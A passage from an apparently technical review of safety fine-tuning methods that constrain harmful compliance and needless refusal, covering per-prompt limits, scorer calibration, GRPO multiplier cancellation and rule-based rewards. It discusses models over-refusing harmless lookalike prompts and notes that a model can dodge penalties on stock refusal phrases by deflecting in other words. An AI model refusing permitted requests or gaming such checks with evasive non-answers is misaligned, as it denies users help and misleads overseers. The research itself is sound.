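The rectified method produced the safest models according to both judges. The cost model's scores are weak evidence because it also supplied the training signal, so the matching result from GPT-4o matters. For Llama 3.2-3B, Peng and colleagues trained the rectified version at 2.5 times the learning rate of Safe RLHF. That difference could explain part of the gap between the two methods, though they treat the comparison as a test of rectification itself.

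These test sets provide little evidence about refusals of harmless prompts, but there is reason to expect more of them under a pointwise harm limit that covers all prompts, because such a limit makes the cost model's mistakes more damaging. In the 100-prompt example, a pointwise limit of 0 forbids every lookalike answer, whereas an average budget can leave some room for those mistakes.

When a refusal cap applies to an average, low refusal rates on some prompts can also offset high rates on others. With a 5% cap averaged over the 80 harmless prompts, the model can refuse each lookalike 20% of the time if it never refuses an ordinary prompt.

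The problem is worse when training caps the average logarithm of the refusal probability, because a logarithm can fall without limit. Suppose the cap is −2 per token (a token is a word or part of a word). If refusals average −3 on the 60 ordinary prompts and 0 on the 20 lookalikes, the overall average is −2.25, which meets the cap even though a log-probability of 0 means the model is certain to refuse the lookalikes. Training can meet the cap this way by making already rare refusals of ordinary prompts, such as recipe requests, even rarer.

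A separate cap for harmless prompts that look harmful would prevent this if the developer knows which prompts those are. A pointwise cap only requires each prompt to be labeled correctly.

### A limit for every prompt

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, put a limit on refusal for each training prompt:

minimize E_harmless[KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

subject to π(refusal | x) ≥ ε_U for every unsafe prompt x, and π(refusal | x) ≤ ε_H for every safe prompt x

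The reference model π_ref is helpful but unsafe. The objective keeps the trained model close to π_ref on harmless prompts but lets it change on unsafe ones. Training requires only harmless instructions with good answers and unsafe prompts paired with a standard refusal, not a reward model or cost model.

Long texts have tiny probabilities, so in practice the method constrains the refusal's average log-probability per token. The limit for safe prompts was −2. In one run with average constraints, the minimum for unsafe prompts was −0.24. For a ten-token refusal, these thresholds correspond to probabilities of about two in a billion on safe prompts and 9% on unsafe ones. The 9% applies to one exact wording, and the model can also refuse in other words.

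Each constraint has its own multiplier for each training prompt, so training can put more pressure on the prompts that violate the limit. A constraint on the average has a single multiplier, which puts the same pressure on prompts that satisfy the limit easily and prompts that violate it badly.

Let v be the amount by which a prompt exceeds its limit, negative if the prompt is within it. The ordinary Lagrangian adds λ · v to the loss. For a neural network this may fail, because the problem isn't convex and the best model for given multipliers need not solve the original problem. Hounie and colleagues therefore use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term instead:

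α · max(0, v + λ/(2α))² − λ²/(4α)

The derivative with respect to v shows how hard training pushes against a violation:

effective weight = max(0, λ + 2α · v)

The weight combines past violations, stored in λ, with the current one. At each step, the algorithm updates the multipliers of the prompts in the batch and then takes one gradient step on the model:

λ_new = λ + η · max(v, −λ/(2α))

In the safety experiments, α was 1,000, η was 1, and training made ten passes over the data. At those settings, a violation of 0.1 immediately adds 200 to the effective weight but raises the multiplier by only 0.1 per pass. While violations are that large, nearly all of the added weight comes from the squared term rather than the learned multipliers. Treating each prompt separately may therefore matter more here than the multipliers.

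Strict limits on every prompt give outliers and labelling errors a great deal of influence. To reduce it, the method can learn an allowance u for each prompt, which loosens the limit from ε to ε + u at a cost of β · u². At the optimum, the marginal cost of the allowance equals the multiplier:

2β · u = λ, so u = λ/(2β)

With β at 10, a prompt whose multiplier is 4 receives an allowance of 0.2. A higher β makes the limits stricter.

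This relaxation is useful but risky for a refusal cap. A harmful prompt mislabelled as harmless tends to have a large multiplier, because the cap conflicts with what the model learns from correctly labelled harmful prompts. The relaxation then reduces the pressure on the model to answer it. But it also loosens the cap on harmless prompts that the model confuses with harmful ones, since their multipliers are large for the same reason. A developer could check the labels of the prompts with the largest multipliers by hand before deciding how much to relax the caps.

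### What the experiment found

Hounie and colleagues started with LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 1,000 long examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. The unsafe prompts came from BeaverTails, a dataset of about 330,000 labelled prompt-response pairs. They kept only examples that at least three annotators had labelled unanimously. They drew 4,200 from each of three categories (violence, financial and property crime, and privacy violations) and held out 600 in total for testing.

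Pointwise constraints reduced the worst violations. Among the 5% of test examples with the highest constraint loss, the average loss was 0.09 with pointwise constraints, 0.31 with average constraints and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. The average KL divergence was also lower with pointwise constraints, at 0.19 compared with 0.38 and 1.9, respectively. The loss figure doesn't separate refusals of safe prompts from failures to refuse unsafe ones.

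To measure helpfulness, the team used AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model, here GPT-5.1, compares answers to ordinary instructions. A win rate of 50% means that the trained model does as well as the starting model, after a correction for length. The table also includes Safe-DPO, a method that trains directly on preference pairs with safety labels:

| Method | AlpacaEval win rate | Unsafe BeaverTails prompts refused | PKU-SafeRLHF responses rated harmless |
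|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| Safe-DPO, strongest setting | 15.7% | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| Average constraints, threshold −0.28 | 44.2% | 70.0% | 88.0% |
| Average constraints, threshold −0.24 | 41.2% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Pointwise constraints | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Relaxed, β = 20 | 46.8% | 73.0% | 76.6% |
| Relaxed, β = 5 | 49.9% | 21.0% | 45.8% |

Hounie and colleagues summarize this as 100% refusal of unsafe prompts with a loss of 5 percentage points in win rate, against a loss of 9 points for average constraints or the baseline methods. The 9-point figure comes from a single run with average constraints, since Safe-DPO never refused more than 74.7% of the unsafe prompts. The gap in win rate between that run and the pointwise run is 3.8 points, and the table doesn't show how much win rates vary between runs.

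The explanation for the gap is also uncertain. Hounie and colleagues attribute it to a much larger KL divergence under average constraints, but their figures are inconsistent. The run with threshold −0.24 has a divergence of 5 in one table and 0.17 in another, and the second value is close to the pointwise run's 0.15.

The advantage of the relaxed version depends on the measure. With β at 20, it refused slightly more BeaverTails prompts than the average-constraint run at −0.28 and had a higher win rate. But on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, a classifier rated only 76.6% of its responses harmless, compared with 88.0% for the average-constraint run.

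### The effect of the cap itself

None of these results isolates the effect of the refusal cap. The paper plots the probability of the standard refusal on ordinary Alpaca instructions, but it gives no refusal rates for harmless prompts, whether ordinary or lookalike. It also includes no run that removes only the cap.

The win rate gives only a rough bound on the refusal rate. If the pointwise model's answers were as good as the starting model's and every refusal lost its comparison, a win rate of 45% would mean the model refused about 10% of the ordinary instructions. The same win rate could equally mean that the model refused none and gave slightly worse answers.

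The cap may have contributed little, because the objective already discourages needless refusal. Suppose the reference model refuses a harmless prompt once in a thousand times and the trained model refuses it half the time. The KL divergence on that prompt is then at least 2.8, which is large compared with the averages in the experiment. But if only 2% of harmless prompts are affected, they add just 0.06 to the average. A pointwise cap could make the most difference on these rare prompts, if the training data include them.

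The harmless prompts in this experiment were general instructions, and capping refusals of those may not protect lookalikes, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) analyses how one training step on harmful prompts changes a lookalike's margin, defined as the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. For a small step, the margin rises if the step points in a direction that also makes refusing the lookalike more likely. Training on harmful prompts can then make the model more likely to refuse the lookalike while refusals of ordinary prompts stay well under their caps.

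A cap that holds on every training prompt may still fail on new ones. When Hounie and colleagues first trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, the constraints changed the probabilities of unsafe responses on the training data but left those on the test data almost unchanged. The effect did carry over to test prompts when they switched to the filtered BeaverTails data. A developer who uses a pointwise cap therefore needs to test it on held-out harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

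With the cap in place, the model still refused 99.8% of held-out unsafe prompts, which came from the same three categories as the training data. The experiment had no run without the cap, so it can't show whether the cap made the model more likely to comply with other kinds of harmful request.

### Refusing in other words

Limiting the probability of one standard refusal doesn't limit the overall refusal rate. Suppose a model declines a harmless prompt every time but spreads its refusals evenly over 1,000 wordings. Each wording has a probability of 0.1%, which satisfies a 1% cap on any one of them. A per-token threshold as low as −2 makes it harder to evade the limit this way, but it still applies only to the wording in the training data.

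The evaluation had a similar gap, because it counted a response as a refusal only if it began with one of four phrases: "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "I do not support" or "I am programmed to be neutral". A model can avoid all four and still not answer, by recommending a professional, as Bai and colleagues' early models did, changing the subject or offering a few generalities. If training penalizes only the stock phrases on harmless prompts, a model can easily avoid the penalty with such evasions.

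Scoring the whole response can catch more refusals. Han's scorer separately estimates the probability that a response declines or deflects the request and the probability that it usefully addresses the request. The cap then also covers evasive answers, but it enforces the correct rate only if the scorer's average refusal probability matches the true refusal rate.

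## Calibrating the scorers that enforce the limits

A scorer does two jobs in constrained training. It ranks the sampled answers to a prompt to determine which ones training makes more likely. Its average over a batch is also the measured rate of harm or refusal, which the multiplier update compares with the limit. A scorer can rank answers well and still give the wrong rate. For instance, cubing every probability it outputs keeps the answers in the same order but turns 0.5 into 0.125.

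Training on comparisons makes this kind of error more likely. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* points out that when annotators compare two harmless answers, the cost model in Safe RLHF has to give one of them a higher cost. The paper also found that the cost model responded more to keywords than to meaning, so it penalized some answers heavily regardless of context.

Han's *Safety as a Budget* examines what a wrong rate does to training.

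### The reward and the two limits

Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model that reads images and text. The scorer estimates up to three probabilities for each response:

- p_h, that it gives substantive help with a harmful request
- p_r, that it declines or deflects a harmless request
- p_f, that it usefully addresses a harmless request

The base reward r₀ depends on the label of the prompt:

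harmful prompt: r₀ = 1 − p_h

harmless prompt: r₀ = 0.65 · p_f + 0.35 · (1 − p_r)

Training maximizes the average of r₀ with 10% limits on average p_h and average p_r. The multipliers λ_h and λ_r add penalties to the reward:

harmful prompt: r = r₀ − λ_h · p_h

harmless prompt: r = r₀ − λ_r · p_r

Han's additive rule updates each multiplier with a step size of 0.5 and a maximum of 10, using a moving average of the measured rate over recent batches.

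Han used two scorers. One was Jev, a proprietary model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text. The other was an open substitute that used Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary language model, with the method from *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026). This method gives the model a numbered list of options and reads off the probability of each number, without further training.

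A separate language model, Qwen3.8-Max, judged the trained models' responses to 1,037 adversarial prompts and 100 harmless ones, none of which Han had used in training. The harm figures below are the percentage of adversarial prompts that led to a harmful response.

### Where the multiplier settles

Let h be the true rate of harm or refusal, ε the limit, and b the scorer's bias, meaning its average minus the true rate. The multiplier stops moving when the measured rate h + b equals ε, so the true rate is then ε − b. A multiplier can also come to rest at either end of its range. Han's Proposition 1 gives the three possibilities:

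| State | Multiplier | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Interior | Between 0 and the maximum | Equal to ε − b |
| Inactive | 0 | At or below ε − b |
| Saturated | At the maximum | At or above ε − b |

The effective target is therefore ε − b. If a scorer understates harm by 5 percentage points, a nominal budget of 10% is effectively 15%.

Han tested this by distorting Jev's probabilities without changing their order. The distortion affected only the penalties and the measured rates, and the base reward used the original scores. The true rate of harm on the labelled training responses was about 0.2.

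| Probabilities used for the limits | Average p_h on labelled training responses | Final λ_h and λ_r, one run | Held-out harm, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised to the power 0.3 | 0.46 | 10 and 10 | 7.1% |
| Unchanged | 0.16 | 1.42 and 0.45 | 7.5% |
| Cubed | 0.05 | 0 and 0 | 12.2% |

Each distortion produced the predicted state in all three runs. With cubed probabilities, the limits became inactive, and harm was no lower than in training without limits. With inflated probabilities, the harm rate was low, but the arbitrary maximum of 10 for λ_h determined that result. A budget of 20% would still have sent λ_h toward 10, because the measured rate would still have been far above the budget.

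### A refusal cap that no model could meet

The open scorer overstated refusal. On a sample of harmless training prompts it reported an average refusal probability of 0.18, while the judge found that the model had refused only 2% of them. With a bias of 0.16, a 10% cap has an effective target of

0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06

Meeting the limit would require the model to refuse −6% of prompts, which is impossible, so λ_r keeps rising however rarely the model refuses. At a measured refusal rate of 0.18, λ_r gains 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 per step, or 3.2 over the 80 steps of training. In Han's run it reached 2.8. At 0.04 per step, it would take 250 steps to reach its maximum.

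A multiplier of 2.8 makes p_r count nine times as much in the reward for harmless prompts, since its weight rises from 0.35 to 3.15. The penalty doesn't apply to harmful prompts, but the same model answers both kinds, and Han concludes that the pressure against refusing also weakened the harm budget. The table shows runs from one random seed:

| Limits | Held-out harm | Refusals of 100 harmless prompts |
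|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 2 |
| Both limits, uncorrected scores | 12.7% | 2 |
| Harm budget only, uncorrected scores | 9.0% | 3 |
| Both limits, refusal cap loosened to 26% | 9.5% | 3 |
| Both limits, calibrated scores | 7.1% | 4 |

Adding the miscalibrated refusal cap to the harm budget raised harm from 9.0% to 12.7% and prevented at most one refusal per 100 harmless prompts. Over three seeds, harm averaged 11.9% with the cap and 9.1% without it. A refusal cap can therefore increase harmful compliance even when the model already refuses far less often than the cap allows.

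The single-seed results also give a rough idea of the noise. Loosening the cap to 26% offsets the bias, and λ_r ended at zero, so that run should resemble the one without a cap. The run in which Han calibrated only the refusal scores should resemble it too, and its harm rate ended at 8.1%. Harm in these three runs ranged from 8.1% to 9.5%, so a difference of about one point between single runs means little. The 3.7-point difference is much larger than that spread.

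A larger model with 8 billion parameters already met the harm budget before training. Uncorrected limits slightly raised harm in this model too, from 3.7% to 4.7%.

### How refusal scorers go wrong

A good calibration score on a general benchmark does not rule out such a bias. Li and Wagle tested the same Qwen3.5-4B model on 231 varied decision questions and found an expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) of only 0.057. Han's result of 0.16 concerns one question, asked about responses that are almost never refusals.

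Other refusal judges also tend to overcount refusals. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of three automatic judges labelled 25 of 50 responses as refusals, while a majority of the human annotators labelled only 20. The panel wrongly called the other five refusals, though the annotators were split two to one on each. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a small language model labelled 218,901 responses from 26 models as refusals. A second screen flagged 36.5% of these as probably not genuine refusals, and human annotators agreed with 123 of the 138 flagged cases they examined.

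Matching stock phrases has the opposite weakness. Keyword matching missed 41 of 94 refusals in a sample of 200 responses in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), mostly because the models had declined in indirect language. Its reported precision of 93% implies that it also wrongly flagged about 4 of the other 106 responses. If those error rates held elsewhere, the bias would depend on the true refusal rate h:

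b = 0.038 · (1 − h) − 0.436 · h

At a true refusal rate of 20%, keyword matching would report about 14%. But at a true rate of 2%, it would report almost 5%, because false alarms on the many real answers outnumber the missed refusals. Harmless prompts usually have low refusal rates, so even a detector that misses many refusals can overstate how often they occur.

When a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, developers can correct its reported rate with a formula from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025):

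true rate ≈ (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of other responses that it does not flag. For the keyword method these are 0.564 and 0.962, so a reported refusal rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of about 12%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a denominator of 0.05, a one-point error in the reported rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected rate.

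The same paper notes that a correction fitted on one model's responses works for another only if the judge makes the same errors on both. This assumption often fails. In *The Alignment Veto*, almost all of the correction applied to two models that tended to write long, hedged, off-topic answers. The assumption also matters within a single training run, because the model changes at every step. In Han's experiment, the refusal bias stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 throughout, but the open scorer understated harm by 0.24 early in training and by only 0.02 over the whole run.

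Harm scores and refusal scores need separate corrections. The language-model judge in *Blind Refusal* (2026) agreed almost perfectly with two human reviewers on whether a response helped, deflected or refused, but it found harm more often than they did.

### Fitting the correction

Han first trained a model without limits and saved its responses to the training prompts throughout the run. The starting model's responses alone would show only the early bias. The Qwen3.8-Max judge then labelled the responses. About 200 labels per question were enough to reduce the open scorer's bias to about 0.01.

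The next step is to fit a map c(p) that turns each score into a corrected probability. Han used isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function closest to the labels. Suppose a scorer gives eight responses these refusal probabilities:

| Score p | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label (1 = refusal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
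| Corrected c(p) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The response scored 0.30 is a refusal, but those scored 0.40 and 0.60 are not. A non-decreasing function can't follow that pattern, so isotonic regression pools the three responses and gives each the average of their labels. The raw scores average 0.34, while the corrected ones average 0.25, which is the true share of refusals. Isotonic regression always matches the average label in the data used to fit it, so developers need to check for bias on held-out labels.

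The map applies to the penalty and to the measured rate:

harmful prompt: r = r₀ − λ_h · c(p_h)

harmless prompt: r = r₀ − λ_r · c(p_r)

The base reward r₀ keeps the raw scores. In the table above, the first four responses all have a corrected value of 0, so a reward made only of corrected values would be the same for all four. When Han put Jev's corrected scores into the base reward as well, harm rose from 5.7% to 7.0%. A smooth map, which doesn't create such ties, showed a similar difference on the open scorer (7.6% against 8.7%). These are single-seed comparisons, and the evidence for keeping raw scores in the base reward is weaker than that for calibrating the limits.

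Even before fitting a map, a developer can use the labels to estimate b. Subtracting that estimate from the limit gives the effective target, and the developer can then check whether a model could reach it.

### Why GRPO cancels the multiplier

Even a calibrated multiplier has no effect if the training algorithm removes it from the reward, and standard GRPO does this on harmful prompts. GRPO gives each sampled response an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

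A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

Here r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe s as a measure of disagreement. For right-or-wrong rewards, s is largest when the responses are split evenly between right and wrong, and zero when they are all right or all wrong.

On a harmful prompt with uncorrected scores, the reward is

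r_i = 1 − p_i − λ_h · p_i = 1 − (1 + λ_h) · p_i

where p_i is the value of p_h for response i. The difference from the group average is −(1 + λ_h) · (p_i − p̄). The standard deviation is (1 + λ_h) · s_p, where s_p is the standard deviation of the harm scores. Dividing one by the other gives

A_i = −(p_i − p̄) / s_p

The factor 1 + λ_h has disappeared. For four responses with harm scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the calculation looks like this:

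| Harm score | Reward at λ_h = 0 | Reward at λ_h = 4 | GRPO advantage at either value | Advantage without division, λ_h = 0 | Advantage without division, λ_h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.07 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.53 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −2.0 | −1.60 | −0.3 | −1.5 |

With calibrated scores, the cancellation is no longer exact because c(p) is not proportional to p. But the calibration map never reverses the order of two responses, and the division still fixes the overall size of the advantages. Across three seeds of standard GRPO with calibrated limits, λ_h rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet harm averaged 10.2%, compared with 8.9% for standard GRPO without limits.

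The refusal multiplier does not cancel in the same way, because the reward on harmless prompts also includes usefulness. Raising λ_r to 2.8 increases the weight on refusal from 0.35 to 3.15 while the weight on usefulness stays at 0.65, and dividing both by the same number does not change their ratio. Standard GRPO can therefore neutralize a harm budget while leaving a biased refusal cap partly in force.

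Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove a general version of this result. When GRPO adds all the terms together before dividing, the effective weight of each one is

λ_k · σ_k / σ_S

where σ_k is the standard deviation of term k within the group and σ_S is that of the combined reward. Two terms with equal multipliers can therefore have very different effects. If one varies five times as much as the other within the group, it counts five times as much. Changing one multiplier also changes σ_S, and with it the effective weight of every other term.

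### Two ways to keep the multiplier

One fix is to remove the division by setting s to 1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this for a different reason, namely that the division weights questions unequally depending on their difficulty. With uncorrected scores, the advantage on harmful prompts becomes −(1 + λ_h) · (p_i − p̄), so a higher multiplier strengthens the push against harmful responses, as in the last two columns of the table.

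Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), removing the division improved a measure of how faithfully models express uncertainty by 0.06 on average. But in *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, and it produced the required format 76% of the time with the division and 0% without it. This may be partly because their correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, while their format reward ranged only from 0 to 1. Han's base reward has no such mismatch because all its parts lie between 0 and 1.

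The other repair, which Girgis and colleagues propose, standardizes each term separately before applying the multiplier:

A_i = z(r₀)_i − λ_h · z(c(p_h))_i

The function z subtracts the group average and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the four-response example, with uncorrected scores and λ_h at 4, the advantages become 5.35, 2.67, 0 and −8.02.

Girgis and colleagues first tested this in a simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a goal while limiting its steps onto lava and its time with a low battery to 1% each. When they combined the rewards before standardizing them, both rates fell almost to zero, even though the multipliers were small. When they standardized the rewards separately, the agent used its allowance and training was more stable. The overly strict agent resembles a model that refuses more than its harm budget requires.

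Their experiments with language models also favoured separate standardization. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give shorter answers to grade-school mathematics problems, subject to limits on errors. The model got 88.7% right with separate standardization and 73.1% with combined rewards. An older reinforcement learning method that trains a second network to predict rewards reached 89.1%, so separate standardization mostly recovered the accuracy that GRPO had lost. None of these experiments involved refusals.

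Separate standardization doesn't preserve the original Lagrangian. A multiplier no longer sets a fixed penalty per unit of harm, because the same difference in scores counts for more in a group where the scores are close together. Four near-identical refusals with harm scores of 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.006 would receive the same advantages as the four responses in the example. In Han's runs, separate standardization also moved the model about twice as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as leaving out the division did.

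### Results with calibrated limits

Calibration helped with both repairs. The table gives held-out harm averaged over three seeds, with the open scorer and both limits at 10%:

| Advantage formula | No limits | Uncorrected limits | Calibrated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 8.9% | Not reported | 10.2% |
| No division | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Separate standardization | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

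Without limits, there is only one term to standardize, so separate standardization is the same as standard GRPO. Removing the division made the model more harmful until calibration made the limits effective. A developer who fixed the advantage formula but not the scorer would have ended at 11.9%, worse than standard GRPO with no limits.

The improvement also appeared on HADES, a set of attacks that hide their intent in images and were not used in training or calibration. Harm on HADES was 28.9% under standard GRPO, 23.6% with uncorrected limits and 12.8% with calibrated ones, using separate standardization.

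Calibration matches the scorer to the judge that supplied the labels, including that judge's mistakes. Another judge, which could see the images, was stricter. It rated 12.6% of responses harmful in a calibrated run, compared with the original judge's 7.1%. It rated 20.8% harmful in the uncorrected run, so the improvement holds even though the absolute rate is uncertain. A human annotator who labelled 200 responses agreed more closely with the original judge. Reweighted to represent the full set, the annotator's labels gave a harmful rate of 11.2% and the original judge's gave 9.9%.

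The original judge both labelled the calibration data and evaluated the finished models, which could have favoured the calibrated runs. However, harm was similar when Llama-3.3-70B labelled the data instead (6.6%, compared with 6.1%).

### Over-refusal and the inactive cap

Han reports that the calibrated models refused 4% of 100 held-out queries from MOSSBench, a set of lookalike prompts, and at most 2% of 400 harmless queries. The 400 are apparently those 100 plus 300 from another benchmark, MSSBench, on which the models refused fewer than 1%. Four refusals on MOSSBench and at most two on MSSBench would be at most 1.5% of the 400, consistent with the reported figure of at most 2%. The 4% is more relevant to over-refusal, but with only 100 queries the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

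Over-refusal on those 100 queries averaged 1.3% under standard GRPO, so lowering the harm rate may have caused a few extra refusals. Simply instructing the starting model to decline harmful requests reduced harm to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25 of the 100 harmless queries.

After Han calibrated the scores, λ_r fell to zero by the end of training, which left the cap inactive. The calibrated results therefore show the benefit of setting an accurate harm budget and no longer overestimating refusals. They don't show that a refusal cap reduces over-refusal, because the models were already refusing far fewer than 10% of harmless prompts. Testing that would require a model whose refusal rate starts above the cap.

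The study is a single-author preprint about one kind of model, trained for 80 steps to give answers under 120 words. An AI research agent wrote and ran the code under Han's direction. The algebra of the cancellation holds for any model, but the size of the scorer's bias and its effect on harm could be quite different in a large text-only model.

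## Penalizing needless refusals in the reward

A refusal penalty lowers the reward by a fixed amount p whenever the model refuses a harmless prompt. Some designs penalize every refusal instead, so developers don't have to label prompts, but this also discourages the refusals they want. In both designs, the developer sets p, and the refusal rate results from training.

### A constraint with a fixed weight

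With a refusal cap, the Lagrangian contains the term −λ_r · (refusal rate − ε_r), and the multiplier λ_r changes during training. If the developer fixes λ_r at p, the part with the limit ε_r becomes a constant and drops out:

maximize E[R] − p · (refusal rate on harmless prompts) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Any harm budget applies as before. A bonus of p for answering has the same effect as the penalty, because the two rewards differ by p for every response to a prompt.

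The penalty is easier to run than a cap because it has no multiplier to update. It also still works when the scorer's refusal probabilities are all too high by the same amount, while that bias can make a cap impossible to meet. If each score were 0.16 too high, every response to a prompt would lose an extra 0.16p in reward, where p is the penalty weight, and the differences in reward between responses would stay the same.

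The drawback is that p doesn't set the refusal rate. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties throughout deep learning, points out that a fixed coefficient gives a satisfactory solution only if it is close to the multiplier the constraint would have produced. Developers don't know that value in advance, so they often find it by trial and error, with a full training run for each attempt.

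In the 100-prompt example with a harm multiplier of 4, answering a lookalike is worth −0.6, and refusing it is now worth −p. Without a KL penalty, any p below 0.6 has no effect and any p above 0.6 makes the model answer all 20 lookalikes, so no penalty reliably produces a 5% refusal rate on harmless prompts. A KL penalty makes this change gradual, but the right p then depends on the starting model. With β at 0.5, a model that initially answers half of the lookalikes needs a p of 1.29 to reach the 5% refusal rate, while one that answers a tenth of them needs 2.39. A cap with an accurate scorer would adjust to either model.

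### How the size of the penalty changes what the model answers

Let q be the probability that a prompt is harmful, as far as the model can tell. A good answer to a harmless prompt earns 1, help with a harmful prompt costs H, and a refusal without a penalty earns 0. The expected value of answering is

(1 − q) − q · H

If the penalty applies to every refusal, refusing is worth −p. The model then does better by answering when

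q < (1 + p) / (1 + H)

If the penalty applies only to refusals of harmless prompts, refusing is worth −p · (1 − q) on average, and the condition becomes

q < (1 + p) / (1 + p + H)

With H = 9, the thresholds are:

| Penalty p | Every refusal penalized | Only refusals of harmless prompts penalized |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Both thresholds rise with p, so either penalty can increase harmful compliance. Accurate labels don't prevent this, because the model is never given them, but they allow the penalty to apply only to refusals of harmless prompts, which keeps the threshold below 1. Penalizing every refusal instead raises the threshold to 1 at p = 9, and the model then answers everything.

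A penalty of p on refusals of harmless prompts only has the same effect on the threshold as dividing H by 1 + p. A refusal penalty of 4 is equivalent to lowering H, the penalty for harmful help, from 9 to 1.8. A team that wants to use this refusal penalty and keep the original threshold of 0.10 has to raise H to 45.

How much harmful compliance a penalty causes depends on how many prompts lie between the old threshold and the new one. Take 1,000 prompts for which the model's probabilities are accurate:

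| Probability of harm q | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Smallest p in the table above at which the model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 693 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 85 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 70 | 30 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 90 | None |

Raising p from 0 to 1 gains 85 good answers and adds 15 harmful ones. Each harmful answer subtracts 9 units, so those 15 outweigh the gain. If H reflects how bad the developer thinks harmful help is, the penalty makes this model worse. A penalty is justified when the model refuses more than H warrants, perhaps because it overestimates q or because earlier training taught it to refuse.

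A penalty also doesn't help the model tell prompts apart. If every q were close to 0 or 1, even a penalty of 4 would cause almost no harmful compliance.

The same calculation gives the threshold implied by any set of reward values. If refusing a harmless prompt loses G and helping with a harmful one loses D, the threshold is G / (G + D). *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives a safe response to a harmful prompt a reward of 1.5 and an unsafe one 0. For a sensitive prompt that the model should answer, a safe answer receives 1.5 and a refusal 0.5. G is therefore 1 and D is 1.5, which makes the threshold 0.40. These rewards favor answering a prompt that has a 39% chance of being harmful, so a developer who would hesitate to do that would need different values.

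Standard GRPO can cancel the effect of these choices, much as it cancels Han's harm multiplier. Suppose two of four sampled responses to a harmless prompt are good answers with rewards of 1, and the other two are refusals with rewards of −p. The standard deviation is (1 + p)/2, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1 for any p. H cancels in the same way on harmful prompts. If every response is either an answer or a refusal, training pushes toward answering whenever q is below 0.5, regardless of p and H. The two fixes for Han's multiplier also apply here.

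### Fitting the penalty to written rules

Developers can fit p so that good responses score higher than bad ones, instead of choosing it by hand. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) developed this approach at OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used such rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini.

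The method starts from a policy that assigns one of three response types to each kind of request. Requests for criminal advice get a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Requests for methods of self-harm get a soft refusal, which also acknowledges the user's emotional state. The model should comply with harmless requests, even those that concern a harmful topic, such as a request to classify a hateful text.

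A grader, itself a language model, then estimates the probability that each of a list of propositions is true of a response. Examples are "contains a short apology", "criticizes the user's request" and "provides a complete and accurate response". The method combines these propositions into five classes, from ideal to disallowed. The class probabilities also count as features, which makes 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance. The total reward is

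R_total = R_helpful + Σ w_i · φ_i

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φ_i is a feature and w_i is its weight.

To find the weights, the team generated four responses of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For each pair in which response a should rank above response b, the fitting procedure minimizes

max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

This loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. If R_helpful scores a good answer 2.5 and a needless refusal 2.0, the rules need to add only 0.5 to the gap. If it scores the refusal 1 higher than the answer, the rules need to add 2. The fitted penalty therefore depends on the reward model it corrects. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type were enough for a low error rate.

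Mu and colleagues compared this with training on helpfulness data alone and with adding human rankings of responses to safety-related prompts. The table gives results for their largest models. It includes unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and lookalike prompts from the XSTest benchmark:

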